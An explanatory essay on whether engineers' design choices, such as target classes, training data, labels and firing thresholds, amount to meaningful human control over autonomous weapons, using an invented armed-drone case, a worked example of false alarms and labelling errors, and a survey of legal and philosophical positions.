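# Whether engineers' design choices count as human control over autonomous weapons

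## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. People must still decide beforehand what the weapon will treat as a target, and its designers, its programmers, and the staff who collect and label the images used to train its software make many of those decisions. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether such decisions amount to human control over the attacks that follow. The answer matters because humanitarian organisations and many states want to make human control a condition of using these weapons.

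In an invented case, an army buys an armed drone. Two years before anyone flies it in combat, engineers at the manufacturer choose the four kinds of object it may attack, called its target classes: tanks, armoured personnel carriers, rocket launchers and "armed pickups", meaning pickup trucks with a heavy weapon mounted on the back. Contractors label the objects in several thousand photographs, and the software learns what each class looks like from these photographs, which are its training data. The software will give every object it detects a score between 0 and 1 for how well the object matches a class. A programmer sets the threshold, the score above which the drone attacks, at 0.90. The team then moves on to other work.

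Two years later, a commander sends the drone to search a stretch of road for an hour. A pickup drives by with something long under a tarpaulin in the back, which could be a machine gun or a bundle of irrigation pipe. The software gives the truck a score of 0.93 as an armed pickup, and the drone fires and destroys it. Nobody in the commander's unit saw the truck beforehand, and the engineers have never heard of the road.

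A tank would be an easier case because it is always military equipment, while a pickup usually becomes a lawful target through how people use it, which can change within a morning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, raised the same difficulty in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Its example is a bus that carries soldiers for a time but has gone back to carrying civilians when the weapon strikes. For that reason the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, a rule that might exclude armed pickups.

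### Autonomous weapon, engagement, design choice

The drone counts as autonomous because no operator acts between the launch and the strike, even though people picked the kinds of target in advance. States have worked on a definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft, keeps a system within the definition even where a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded that a preset class of targets does not take a system out of the definition if the system itself determines which objects in the class to engage. The chair added that the definition rests on what a system can do, whatever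 its designers intended.

Calling a weapon "autonomous" means that no operator acts at one stage, but it leaves open how much influence people had earlier. Anyone who infers from a weapon's autonomy that nobody controlled it is assuming the answer to the question in dispute.

An engagement is one use of force against one target. Destroying the pickup is an engagement, which doesn't include the hour of searching. If the drone had also hit a rocket launcher ten minutes later, that would have been another engagement, even though the commander launched the drone only once. "Attack" is a looser word. Some people use it for the whole mission and others for a single strike, which causes some of the disagreement described below.

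A design choice is a decision, made while building or updating a weapon, that fixes how the weapon will respond to what it senses. The list of four classes and the threshold of 0.90 are both design choices. The commander's decision to search this road at this hour is not, although it affected what happened to the truck just as much. Some cases are borderline. If the manufacturer had let the unit set its own threshold before each flight, the 0.90 would have been the unit's decision, and the design choice would have been to offer the setting and limit its range. "Engineers" here means everyone who makes design choices or prepares the data behind them, including the contractors who labelled the photographs.

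### Meaningful human control

The remaining term, meaningful human control, is the standard that people and not machines must control the use of force in more than name. Nearly every detail of it is disputed. The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, its Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft searching an area for "a particular target type". The ministry called it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, much like the drone over the road. It thought that firing this way would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles involved.

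Article 36 saw that a promise of human control alone might cover such an aircraft, since somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters. It added the word "meaningful" to prevent that reading. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that meaningful control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

The 2013 paper set out three minimum requirements. First, the operator and others who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the effects the weapon will have there, and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to initiate the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable.

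In the pickup case, the commander knew the road and the mission, but nobody knew that this truck had become a target, let alone why. The launch counts as a positive action if "the attack" means the whole mission, but not if it means the strike on the truck. Accountability falls on the commander and the unit. None of the three requirements covers the engineers, because all three concern people close to a particular attack and the engineers finished their work two years earlier.

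The omission looks deliberate. Article 36 observed that no one envisages a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human setting certain parameters of its mission, but judged that setting these alone was "clearly not sufficient human control". It said control had to extend to individual attacks. It allowed that a single attack might include several target objects, but said control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely thought about target and context. Elsewhere, Article 36 has called for human beings to make legal decisions and reason morally about each individual attack. An engineer choosing a threshold may reason morally about trucks in general, but cannot reason about the particular truck the weapon later attacks.

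Still, the 2013 paper gives design a supporting role. Some ships already carried anti-missile systems that fire automatically, and Article 36 noted the usual argument that these are lawful because the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where and for how long it runs. It complained that the doctrine note gave no guidance on how to define target indicators and operational context so that together they secure control of the individual attack. Engineers set the target indicators, so on this view their work can help an operator have control, which is a weaker claim than saying the engineers have control themselves.

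Once the phrase caught on, many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks". As the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, this made it unclear whether the thing under control was the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. The difference matters a lot for engineers, who are obvious candidates for having control over a weapon system they built but weak candidates for having control over the strike on the pickup.

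Governments have also declined to settle on the phrase. The US Department of Defense uses "appropriate human judgment", and the expert group's draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording matters because a person could exercise judgement about the use of force just once, well in advance, and "appropriate" does not specify when that is good enough.

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to each of Article 36's requirements. She argues that the information requirement adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict (the rules on conduct in war) already requires commanders to gather information before an attack. In her view, requiring a positive action for every strike would lose the speed that makes autonomy attractive. She also argues that accountability is not a form of control, because it comes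 after the event and control must affect how the weapon behaves.

The complaint about speed will not persuade anyone who thinks that some weapons should be slower. The point about accountability is better. People who expect to answer for a result may well take more care, but being answerable for a strike is different from controlling it, and a definition that includes both makes it hard to ask whether someone could have one without the other. Trabucco then asks whether developers themselves exercise meaningful human control by creating the architecture that limits a system's behaviour. Trabucco leaves this open, declining to locate control in any one stage of a weapon's life or to say that all the stages together add up to it.

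### Four questions

Part of the difficulty is that "do design choices count as human control?" bundles together several questions which can have different answers.

1. Do design choices shape engagements? This is a matter of fact. In the invented case they plainly do: with the threshold at 0.95, a truck that scored 0.93 would have driven on. How far engineers' decisions govern what real weapons do, on roads and in weather that no one photographed, takes more work to establish.

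2. Is shaping an engagement the same as controlling it? Whoever built the road also shaped this one, since without the road there would have been no truck on it, and nobody would say that the road builders controlled the strike. The engineers differ from them in obvious ways. They meant to influence what the drone attacks, and they had some idea of how their settings would do so. Whether that is enough for control depends on what control is, which is a philosophical matter.

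3. If it is control, is it enough without any later human decision? A mechanic who fits a speed limiter to a lorry controls how fast it can go, and the lorry still needs a driver. Someone could grant that the engineers had real control over the strike on the pickup and deny that it was the kind, or the amount, that morality or law should demand.

4. Are the engineers responsible for the result? Control and responsibility often go together, but they can separate. An engineer whom the buyer deceived about the drone's intended use might have had control and deserve no blame. A contractor who labelled photographs carelessly, and whose work moved the score by a hair, might deserve blame without having controlled anything.

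Design choices could not count as control if they did not shape engagements, but nobody serious denies that they do. The remaining questions are separate, and people who seem to disagree about one are often disagreeing about another. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR for *Killer robots* (2026) that having life-and-death decisions "determined by programming" crosses a moral red line. Taken literally, her remark concedes a great deal to the other side, because if programming determines the decision, then design choices shape engagements very thoroughly, and a human did the programming. The objection has to be that this is the wrong sort of control, or too little of it. Hinds also said that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force, which leaves open whether the engineers share that responsibility.

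The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone notes that engineers' decisions lie behind every strike and concludes that humans are in control and there is nothing to regulate. Anyone who reasons this way assumes, without argument, that shaping a weapon's behavior is a form of control and that this control is sufficient.

### Why the answer is still open in law

Existing law does not settle the question. The NGO Article 36 conceded in 2013 that no rule explicitly required meaningful human control over individual attacks, and it wanted a treaty for that reason. Trabucco disagrees with Article 36 but also finds no explicit requirement of human control in the law of armed conflict.

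States could have changed this in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. That week, the ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can stop an agreement. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR reported that the eventual rules could be legally binding or optional. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia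 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, that "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" at about half past three in the morning because Russia would not accept "negotiate".

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair told a later United Nations meeting. The delegates who take up this work will have that report but no agreed account of control. The draft of December 2025 called for human judgement and control across a weapon's whole life cycle, without saying how much of it could come from the people who design the weapon. Just before the group adopted the final report, Türkiye put on record that the text's references to control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that fielded the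 drone in the example could therefore maintain that its engineers had supplied the control the text calls for, and no treaty would settle the matter if another government disagreed.

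## How target classes, training data and thresholds shape later attacks

The drone over the road fired because its software produced a score of 0.93, above the 0.90 threshold a programmer had chosen. Nobody chose the score directly, but it depended on other people's decisions about which classes to include, which photographs to use and how to label the things in them. Different people make these design decisions, in roughly this order: the list of classes, data, labels, training, the threshold, the operator's screen and later updates.

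### Choosing what counts as a target

In the invented case, the manufacturer's engineers drew up the list of classes. In practice, a military customer would normally have a large say in it, and lawyers may too. *Are Programmers in or out of Control* (2024), a chapter on criminal responsibility, suggests that programmers will need help from military lawyers and operators because the law of armed conflict is more specialised than, for example, traffic rules.

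The list of target classes determines which distinctions the weapon can draw. If it contains "armed pickup" but has no entry for police pickups, the weapon can treat a police pickup only as an armed pickup or as nothing of interest. An extreme example comes from *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, in which Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), a team from European defence companies and research institutes, tested how well detectors trained on civilian pictures worked on military footage. To make the comparison possible, they put tanks, army trucks, buses and cars into one class, "vehicle". A weapon with that class list could not tell a tank from a bus, however well it performed. Under their mapping from one civilian collection, even a hot-air balloon counted as a vehicle. They did not intend these detectors for use in the field,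 and they noted that a human operator would have to judge what threat each vehicle posed.

Because a sensor cannot detect a class such as "tank" directly, somebody has to turn the class into a target profile, the set of sensed features that the weapon treats as marking a target. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and argues that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have one. The features, such as a shape or a pattern of heat, are stand-ins for the target. Article 36 (2013) called them "proxy indicators" in a memo for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ICRC (2026) argues in a position paper that because many objects can fit one profile, the user cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly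 when or where.

Engineers can write a target profile by hand, as they do for weapons that attack radars. A radar sends out pulses at a characteristic rate, so engineers can list the rates of the radars they want to destroy. According to Air Power Australia, a website on military aviation, the American HARM missile's seeker recognises the pulse rates of threatening radars, and its software can pick the most dangerous one if the radar the crew fired at shuts down. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), needs no crew to pick a radar. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) presents it as a fully autonomous weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars.

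The Federation of American Scientists notes that anti-radar missiles cannot tell friend from foe, and that friendly, enemy and neutral radars can look alike because they share a limited range of usable frequencies. A hand-written target profile can therefore match a friendly or neutral radar. But when this happens, an investigator can find the entry that the signal matched, and an engineer can delete it.

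To train the drone's software to recognise an armed pickup, its engineers supplied labelled photographs instead of a written description. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the software's scores agreed with the labels. Those numbers are still a target profile, but nobody can tell by reading them what the software will respond to. The only way to find out is to run experiments.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) tests whether a network can identify military vehicles from the ground around them. It uses the standard test set of synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from radar echoes and show ten types of vehicle. A network trained on the whole images named the right type 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a narrow frame of ground with no vehicle in it, and trained a network on what remained.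 That network still named the right type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the ground around each vehicle contained clues to its type.

This does not prove that the network with the 99.1% score was using the ground. An experiment on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types gives stronger evidence. A network that scored 96.8% in the scenery it had trained on fell to 22.8% in new scenery, while one that Shaya trained and tested on the vehicles alone reached 30.8%. In the new places the background was misleading the network. The engineers chose images from which the network learned to use the ground to identify vehicles, so they shaped what the system responds to without deciding on that rule or knowing about it. Militaries use both kinds of profile. The Patriot air-defence system sorted incoming objects by written rules, while Lavender, an Israeli system that scored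 people as suspected militants, learned from examples.

### Collecting and labelling the examples

Whoever collects the training examples determines the range of objects the software is trained on. Liezenga and colleagues tested their detectors, which were trained on civilian images, on footage of military vehicles and people filmed in France and Norway, and the results were poor. The best detector reached 29.3% average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. On small objects filmed from the air, as a truck would often appear to a drone, none got above 10% on a stricter version of the score. These figures slightly overstate the failure, because detectors sometimes lost marks for finding a tank but drawing a box that left out its gun barrel. Even so, the team concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

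Such images are scarce, so the people who hold them gain some influence over weapons that others build. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies and Ukrainian companies the use of the country's drone footage for training. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that a centre inside the defence ministry manages the data, partners may train on the videos but not take them away, and operators with combat experience annotate them. An American company, Enabled Intelligence, has also opened half a million hours of Ukrainian combat footage to developers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). An engineer elsewhere could build a weapon using examples that other people filmed, selected and labelled.

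Gaps in training data and engineers' assumptions about what marks an enemy can lead a weapon to attack the wrong people. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes several hypothetical cases that 15 experts discussed at a SIPRI workshop. In one, engineers had trained an anti-personnel weapon to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Participants objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so a collection of battlefield images will contain few examples of it. In another case, a weapon that recognised temporary command centres by features such as their layout and building materials might mistake a religious gathering around a building for military activity. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must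 be taken to address bias in military AI*, add the example of a system built on the assumption that prepaid phone cards mark an enemy, in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. These examples are expert judgements about plausible failures, without error rates, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

Next, a labeller marks an object in an image and gives it a class, and the training software treats that label as correct. People outside the programming team often do this work. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Other interviewees put more weight on the quantity of data or the engineering around it, but developers broadly agreed that battlefield data is uneven.

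The best recent measurements of label quality come from civilian images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348, partly because the original labellers had deliberately left some regions out. Wrong classes were much rarer than missing objects, at 2.6% in KITTI and under 1% in the other three. In some of the datasets, people who saw a suggested class tended to agree with it when they were unsure, though this tendency was weak or absent in KITTI.

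Military labellers often have less information to work with. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* that radar echoes are hard to interpret by eye, and that even experts label them inconsistently when a target is faint against its surroundings. They distinguish random mistakes from mistakes that depend on the object. For example, a labeller is more likely to mistake a small boat than a large ship for a buoy. Because mistakes of this second kind are consistent, they teach the software a false pattern, whereas random ones mostly make what it learns less precise.

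### Training

Machine-learning engineers choose the type of network, the earlier model it starts from, and the formula that measures its errors during training. These choices can change the profile without changing the score engineers check. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. The two did almost equally well on whole images from the same collections. With the vehicles blanked out, the radar model scored 4 to 6 points higher, so it was drawing more information from the ground. An engineer who compared them only on the usual benchmark would not have seen this difference.

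Training can also limit the damage from bad labels. Zang and colleagues found that with the usual error formulas, detection got markedly worse as they corrupted more labels. Their replacement formula kept detection fairly steady in a two-class task as long as fewer than half of the labels were wrong. But they could see this only because they kept a separate test set with correct labels.

### Threshold, screen and updates

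A lower threshold catches more real targets but also more things that only resemble them. Better software can improve this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. Zang and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at one in 10,000 and then measured how many real targets their detector found. A programmer can set that rate, but engineering alone can't determine what it should be. Liezenga and colleagues consider the meaning of "reasonable performance" in military use an open question, and think it depends heavily on context.

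The unit that launched the drone may still be able to watch it and call it off, but designers determine how useful that ability is. They could show the operator the label "armed pickup" with a confidence score of 0.93, or only a red box, or they could add a picture of the vehicle and a few seconds in which to cancel. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* counts the presentation of data among developers' key decisions, and warns that an interface which hides uncertainty or limits the override makes human intervention more symbolic than real. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), on American combat software, cautions that a right to intervene does not guarantee real judgement when one operator is supervising several aircraft at a high tempo.

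An update can change all of these decisions after the weapon has entered service. In the invented case, two years passed between the design work and the strike, which is a long time by current standards. CEPA's *Ukraine’s world beating combat library opens for business* puts the innovation cycle at the Ukrainian front at months or sometimes weeks, and Steckler and Winter-Levy note that battlefield data loses value as a conflict changes. SIPRI uses the term data drift for the growing mismatch between the training data and conditions on the ground. It points out that the share of people with disabilities may rise from around 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict, so a dataset that once matched the population would no longer do so.

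Updating is the obvious remedy, but it makes it harder to tell whose design choices applied when the weapon fired. The Lieber Institute post describes a three-hour test flight in April 2026 during which control of one aircraft passed between autonomy software from three companies. The flight tested how well the software could be exchanged and involved no attacks. If armed aircraft work the same way, an investigator will first have to establish which company's software was running. The post also notes that rapid updates make auditable records hard to keep current.

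### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose the drone's engineers are choosing between the original threshold of 0.90 and a stricter one of 0.95. The scores do not measure how often the drone will be right, so the engineers test this on labelled images. With the original threshold, the drone attacks 90% of the military vehicles it meets and 2% of the civilian ones. With the stricter threshold, it attacks 70% of the military vehicles and 0.2% of the civilian ones.

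The army may send the drone to two places. One is a desert with 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, and the other is a town road with 5 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Assume for now that the drone meets each vehicle once and that its error rates are the same in both places.

| Place and threshold | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles |
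|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, A | 45 | 1 | 2% |
| Desert, B | 35 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Town road, A | 4.5 | 20 | 82% |
| Town road, B | 3.5 | 2 | 36% |

The fractions are averages over many missions, so 0.1 means one civilian vehicle attacked every ten missions. The number of civilian vehicles attacked is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number present. Switching from threshold B to threshold A raises the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 2%, which makes civilian losses ten times higher in either place. The town has 1,000 civilian vehicles and the desert has 50, so losses are twenty times higher in the town with either threshold.

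Engineers set the threshold, and whoever sends the drone chooses the location. In this example, the location can matter more than the threshold, because the drone hits two civilian vehicles on the town road with the strict setting and one in the desert with the loose setting.

The last column shows why a high score is poor evidence that a particular truck is military. With threshold A, the drone attacks only vehicles that score above 0.90. Nearly all of the vehicles it attacks in the desert are military, but about four in five on the town road are civilian. The software and the required score are the same in both places, but the town has so many civilian vehicles that even the small fraction that scores above 0.90 outnumbers the real targets.

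The trade-off between missed targets and civilian losses also depends on the place. In the desert, changing from A to B spares 0.9 civilian vehicles on average and lets ten military vehicles go. On the town road, it spares 18 civilian vehicles and lets one military vehicle go. An engineer who fixes one threshold for every mission is making this trade-off and may not know where it will apply. Letting the unit adjust the threshold would give part of that decision to people who know the place. How much of this the engineers could foresee is a separate question.

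### A labelling error in the same example

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles on the town road are police pickups, and that the police there take no part in the fighting. The contractors who labelled the training photographs mistook such pickups for military vehicles and labelled them all that way. As a result, the software detects police pickups as reliably as it detects tanks.

With threshold B, the drone attacks 70% of these 40 civilian vehicles, or 28, and 0.2% of the other 960, or about 2. Civilian losses rise from 2 vehicles to about 30, although nobody has changed the threshold.

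The usual safeguards do little to protect the police pickups. A stricter threshold protects vehicles that merely resemble a target, because they tend to score lower. The pickups score high because they match exactly what the software learned to look for. With threshold A, the drone would have attacked 36 of them, so the stricter threshold saves only eight.

Testing does not help either if the test images carry the same labels. Suppose the engineers test the drone on this same mix of traffic. By their labels, it contains 45 military vehicles (the 5 real ones and the 40 police pickups) and 960 civilian ones. The drone attacks 31.5 of the 45, or 70%, and 0.2% of the rest, which matches the specification. The test counts all 28 attacks on police vehicles as correct, so even a careful engineer would see nothing to fix in the results.

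The training method that Zang and colleagues propose offers no guarantee against this either. When the chance of a wrong label varies between samples, their proof for two classes requires that chance to be below one half for every sample, but for the police pickups it is 100%. Someone has to check the images again, preferably a person who knows what the local police drive and has not seen the existing labels, because Penquitt and colleagues found that people tended to agree with suggested labels in some collections. They also found that switching from the old labels to the corrected ones changed detectors' scores substantially but left their ranking much the same. An army that uses such tests to choose between two systems may therefore pick the better one but misjudge how often it will be wrong.

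### The same rule in another place

The example assumed that the drone's error rates are the same in the desert and in the town, which was optimistic. Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy in new scenery. It had to name one of 40 vehicle types, which is harder than separating military vehicles from civilian ones, so the drone's accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall by as much. Other sensors have the same weakness. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that existing detectors performed significantly worse at finding tiny ships in infrared images taken from space, which were very different from the other data in the study. If the drone's false-alarm rate with threshold B were 1% on the town road instead of 0.2%, it would hit ten civilian vehicles there instead of two.

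Shaya also found that software may give no warning when its input is unfamiliar. In one test, the training images showed most vehicle types from the angle used in the test, but showed some types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network named those types correctly just 9% of the time. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the types it had been trained on from the test angle, and it had no "unknown" option. Such errors are a nuisance for an analyst with time to check, but in an autonomous weapon, a wrong label from the list of target classes can be enough to start an attack. As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests using the angle of each image, which is available to the system, to pass the decision to a human analyst whenever the training images for a candidate type come from angles too far away. The designers of a weapon could have it hold fire in the same circumstances, which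 would mean writing part of the rule by hand again, for a danger they had already thought of.

Unforeseen dangers are harder to guard against in design, and many proposals instead limit where the weapon may go. Bruun and Bo would confine autonomous weapons to situations that don't depend on judging human activity, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes an April 2026 summary in which the chair of the expert group calls on states to keep these weapons within a defined perimeter. Engineers can build such a limit into the software, but a mission planner usually has to set the boundary.

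The engineers' work thus fixes which sensor readings trigger an attack. The same rule applies wherever the army sends the drone. With threshold B and correct labels, the drone attacks one civilian vehicle per ten missions over the desert and twenty per ten missions over the town road, and the software does not determine which of those missions it will fly.

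## The argument that software is human control exercised in advance

The simplest reason for counting the engineers' work as control is that a program is a set of human instructions, which a machine carries out later. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, gave that reason in *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), a post on the law blog of the ICRC. The blog carries its contributors' own views, and the ICRC itself favours much tighter limits. McFarland's argument has three premises:

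1. People write the software that runs an autonomous weapon.
2. Unless something malfunctions, that software determines how the weapon behaves, including whether and in what circumstances it attacks.
3. When a machine carries out a process that people specified, people are controlling what it does.

McFarland concludes that the software is a means of human control, even if no one can watch the weapon or intervene while it operates. His conclusion depends on the premise about specified processes, which he does not state explicitly.

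On this account, nobody hands a decision over to a machine, because a machine cannot make one. An army that picks an autonomous weapon over a manual one is choosing when people will decide. They can decide "live", during the attack, or define a decision process beforehand for a computer to execute. In the pickup case, the engineers decided what would count as an armed pickup and the commander decided to send a drone with that rule down that road, so there was no decision left for the drone to make. McFarland accepts that the commander's decision may change character. It can still be a choice of a single target, or it can be broad and "more policy-like", with the software determining the individual targets.

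For him, meaningful human control means using whatever measures, human or technical, will keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. He does not claim that software always supplies enough control. Attackers must do everything feasible to attack only lawful targets, and must call off an attack if circumstances change. An army could meet those duties in some places by relying on the weapon, but in others it would need people closely involved. A government that sent the drone out with no later checks would have to show that the software was good enough for this road, not just that people wrote it.

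### A decision procedure in an office building

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) reaches a similar view while attacking the idea that autonomous weapons leave harms for which no one is responsible. He says its proponents picture the weapon as making genuine decisions without being answerable for them, which he considers incoherent. In his view, the weapon is either an agent, which can bear responsibility and may also have rights, or an institution in physical form. A shorter version, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), adds that it makes no moral difference whether collective decision procedures take the form of software or of an office building full of workers. *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), a New York Times opinion essay by a military ethicist who served in Iraq, similarly argues that programmers write their intentions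 into the software and that a group of people could carry out the identical procedure by hand.

Suppose the army replaced the drone's computer with a hall full of clerks. Each clerk receives a few numbers from the camera, does the sums a manual prescribes and passes the result to the next desk. The last clerk gets 0.93, sees in the manual that anything above 0.90 should be hit with a missile, and telephones the order to fire. No clerk chose the truck, and it would be odd to say that the building did. Anyone looking for the decision would look to the people who wrote the manual and to whoever told the clerks to apply it to that road.

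This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine made a decision of its own. It is weaker as an argument that the engineers were in control, because it is possible that neither the machine nor any person was. Robillard spreads responsibility over everyone who built the weapon and put it to use, so on his view the engineers are responsible for at most part of the decision. He also concedes that what the weapon does may not match what any of these people intended, which he attributes to the blind spots of collective action in general. When the departments of a bank each follow their own rules and together ruin a customer whom nobody meant to harm, few people would say that the people who wrote the rules controlled the result.

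The comparison also overlooks a clerk's freedom not to order a strike. The clerk with the telephone might look at the picture, wonder whether it shows irrigation pipe and put the receiver down, even if the manual and the law both allow the strike. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against fully autonomous weapons on this freedom. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, and they regard the human capacity to hold back as central to keeping war humane. They accept for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon might be more precise than a soldier and follow the law better, but object that it would systematically apply force to the full extent the law allows.

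An engineer could answer that restraint is programmable too. The drone could be programmed to hold fire on any vehicle driving away from the front, even where the law permits an attack. But that would be one more general rule, written by someone who could not see the truck, and Shany and Shereshevsky care about a person's freedom to go further than the rules require. McFarland suggests that if considerations of humanity or dignity are persuasive, they support a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement, and that presenting them as points about control only causes confusion. He seems right about the word "control", since nobody would call a drone out of control because it never shows mercy. But a state that accepted his distinction would still have to decide whether mercy matters, which his argument from software does not address.

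### Control in layers

Heather Roff, a researcher on military AI and ethics, worked with Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 to define his phrase "meaningful human control" more fully. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, divide control into three layers: before hostilities, during them and afterwards. Design belongs to the first layer, along with development, acquisition and training. The second is the commander's use of the weapon in a particular attack, and the third is the arrangements for holding people to account. Each layer affects the others. A commander cannot predict what an unreliable weapon will do, and an engineer who expects to answer for failures has a reason to prevent them.

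Roff and Moyes give engineers a place in human control. They say the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should degrade gracefully when something breaks, and its interface should suit the person who will use it, not "an ideal user in a lab". But they deny that these qualities are sufficient. They argue that predictability depends partly on the surroundings. A weapon that behaves predictably in the desert may not do so in a town, so its makers also have to supply guidance and limits on where it may be used.

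Roff and Moyes set a still stricter requirement for the attack itself. They require human control at the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement, which they consider to be the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements. They say that an order from a commander at the operational or strategic level cannot replace it. If a general's order is too remote to count, a threshold that a programmer set two years earlier must be too. Under their standard, an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order, although they admit that nobody has settled how large an area or how long a period one attack can cover.

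Roff's later writing is sometimes closer to McFarland's. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law, she complains that a decade of debate has mistaken human control for physical control. She argues that no one has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, from slings and longbows to nuclear weapons. She defines control as the processes and rules people create to govern the use of force. She imagines an aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses threats with its onboard processors, picks a missile, fires it and flies home. She writes that this aircraft might well satisfy meaningful human control, or might not.

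Roff's account of authority gives a reason to doubt that engineers exercise control, even if control consists of rules and engineers write them. People in a military chain of command hold varying degrees of authority to use force, and they can delegate some of it, permissibly or impermissibly. Roff thinks most disputes about autonomous weapons are really about the limits of permissible delegation. An engineer at a manufacturer has no authority to use force and so has none to delegate. The figure of 0.90 is a technical setting until the army accepts the drone and a commander sends it out, when it becomes part of how an armed force uses violence.

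### Trabucco's embedded judgement

Lena Trabucco's three-part series in *International Law Studies* (2025) presents the most detailed version of the layered view. The first article covers design and development, and the other two cover commanders and operators. In her summary for Just Security, she treats human control as a series of judgements that different people embed in a weapon over its life, rather than one act by one person at one moment.

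Trabucco stresses that developers' choices have legal consequences long before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For the drone, that means examining its classes and its data. If lawyers are consulted only at the end, engineers will already have decided questions of legal compliance that they thought were purely technical. She therefore wants legal advisers involved from the beginning.

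Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and they can confine it to an area, a period or a category of military objective. They also oversee training, maintenance and updates, and may need to arrange a new legal review if an update changes the weapon substantially. Testing can't show them everything the weapon will do, especially against an enemy who adapts. Trabucco thinks commanders need a thorough grasp of the risks, but don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb. She thinks the limits they set can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

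Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop an engagement that is going wrong. Trabucco thinks that in some ways they have the least control of anyone, although people tend to treat them as the main safeguard in public debate. An operator watching a screen may trust the machine's suggestions too readily, lose concentration over a long quiet shift or fail to keep up when events move fast.

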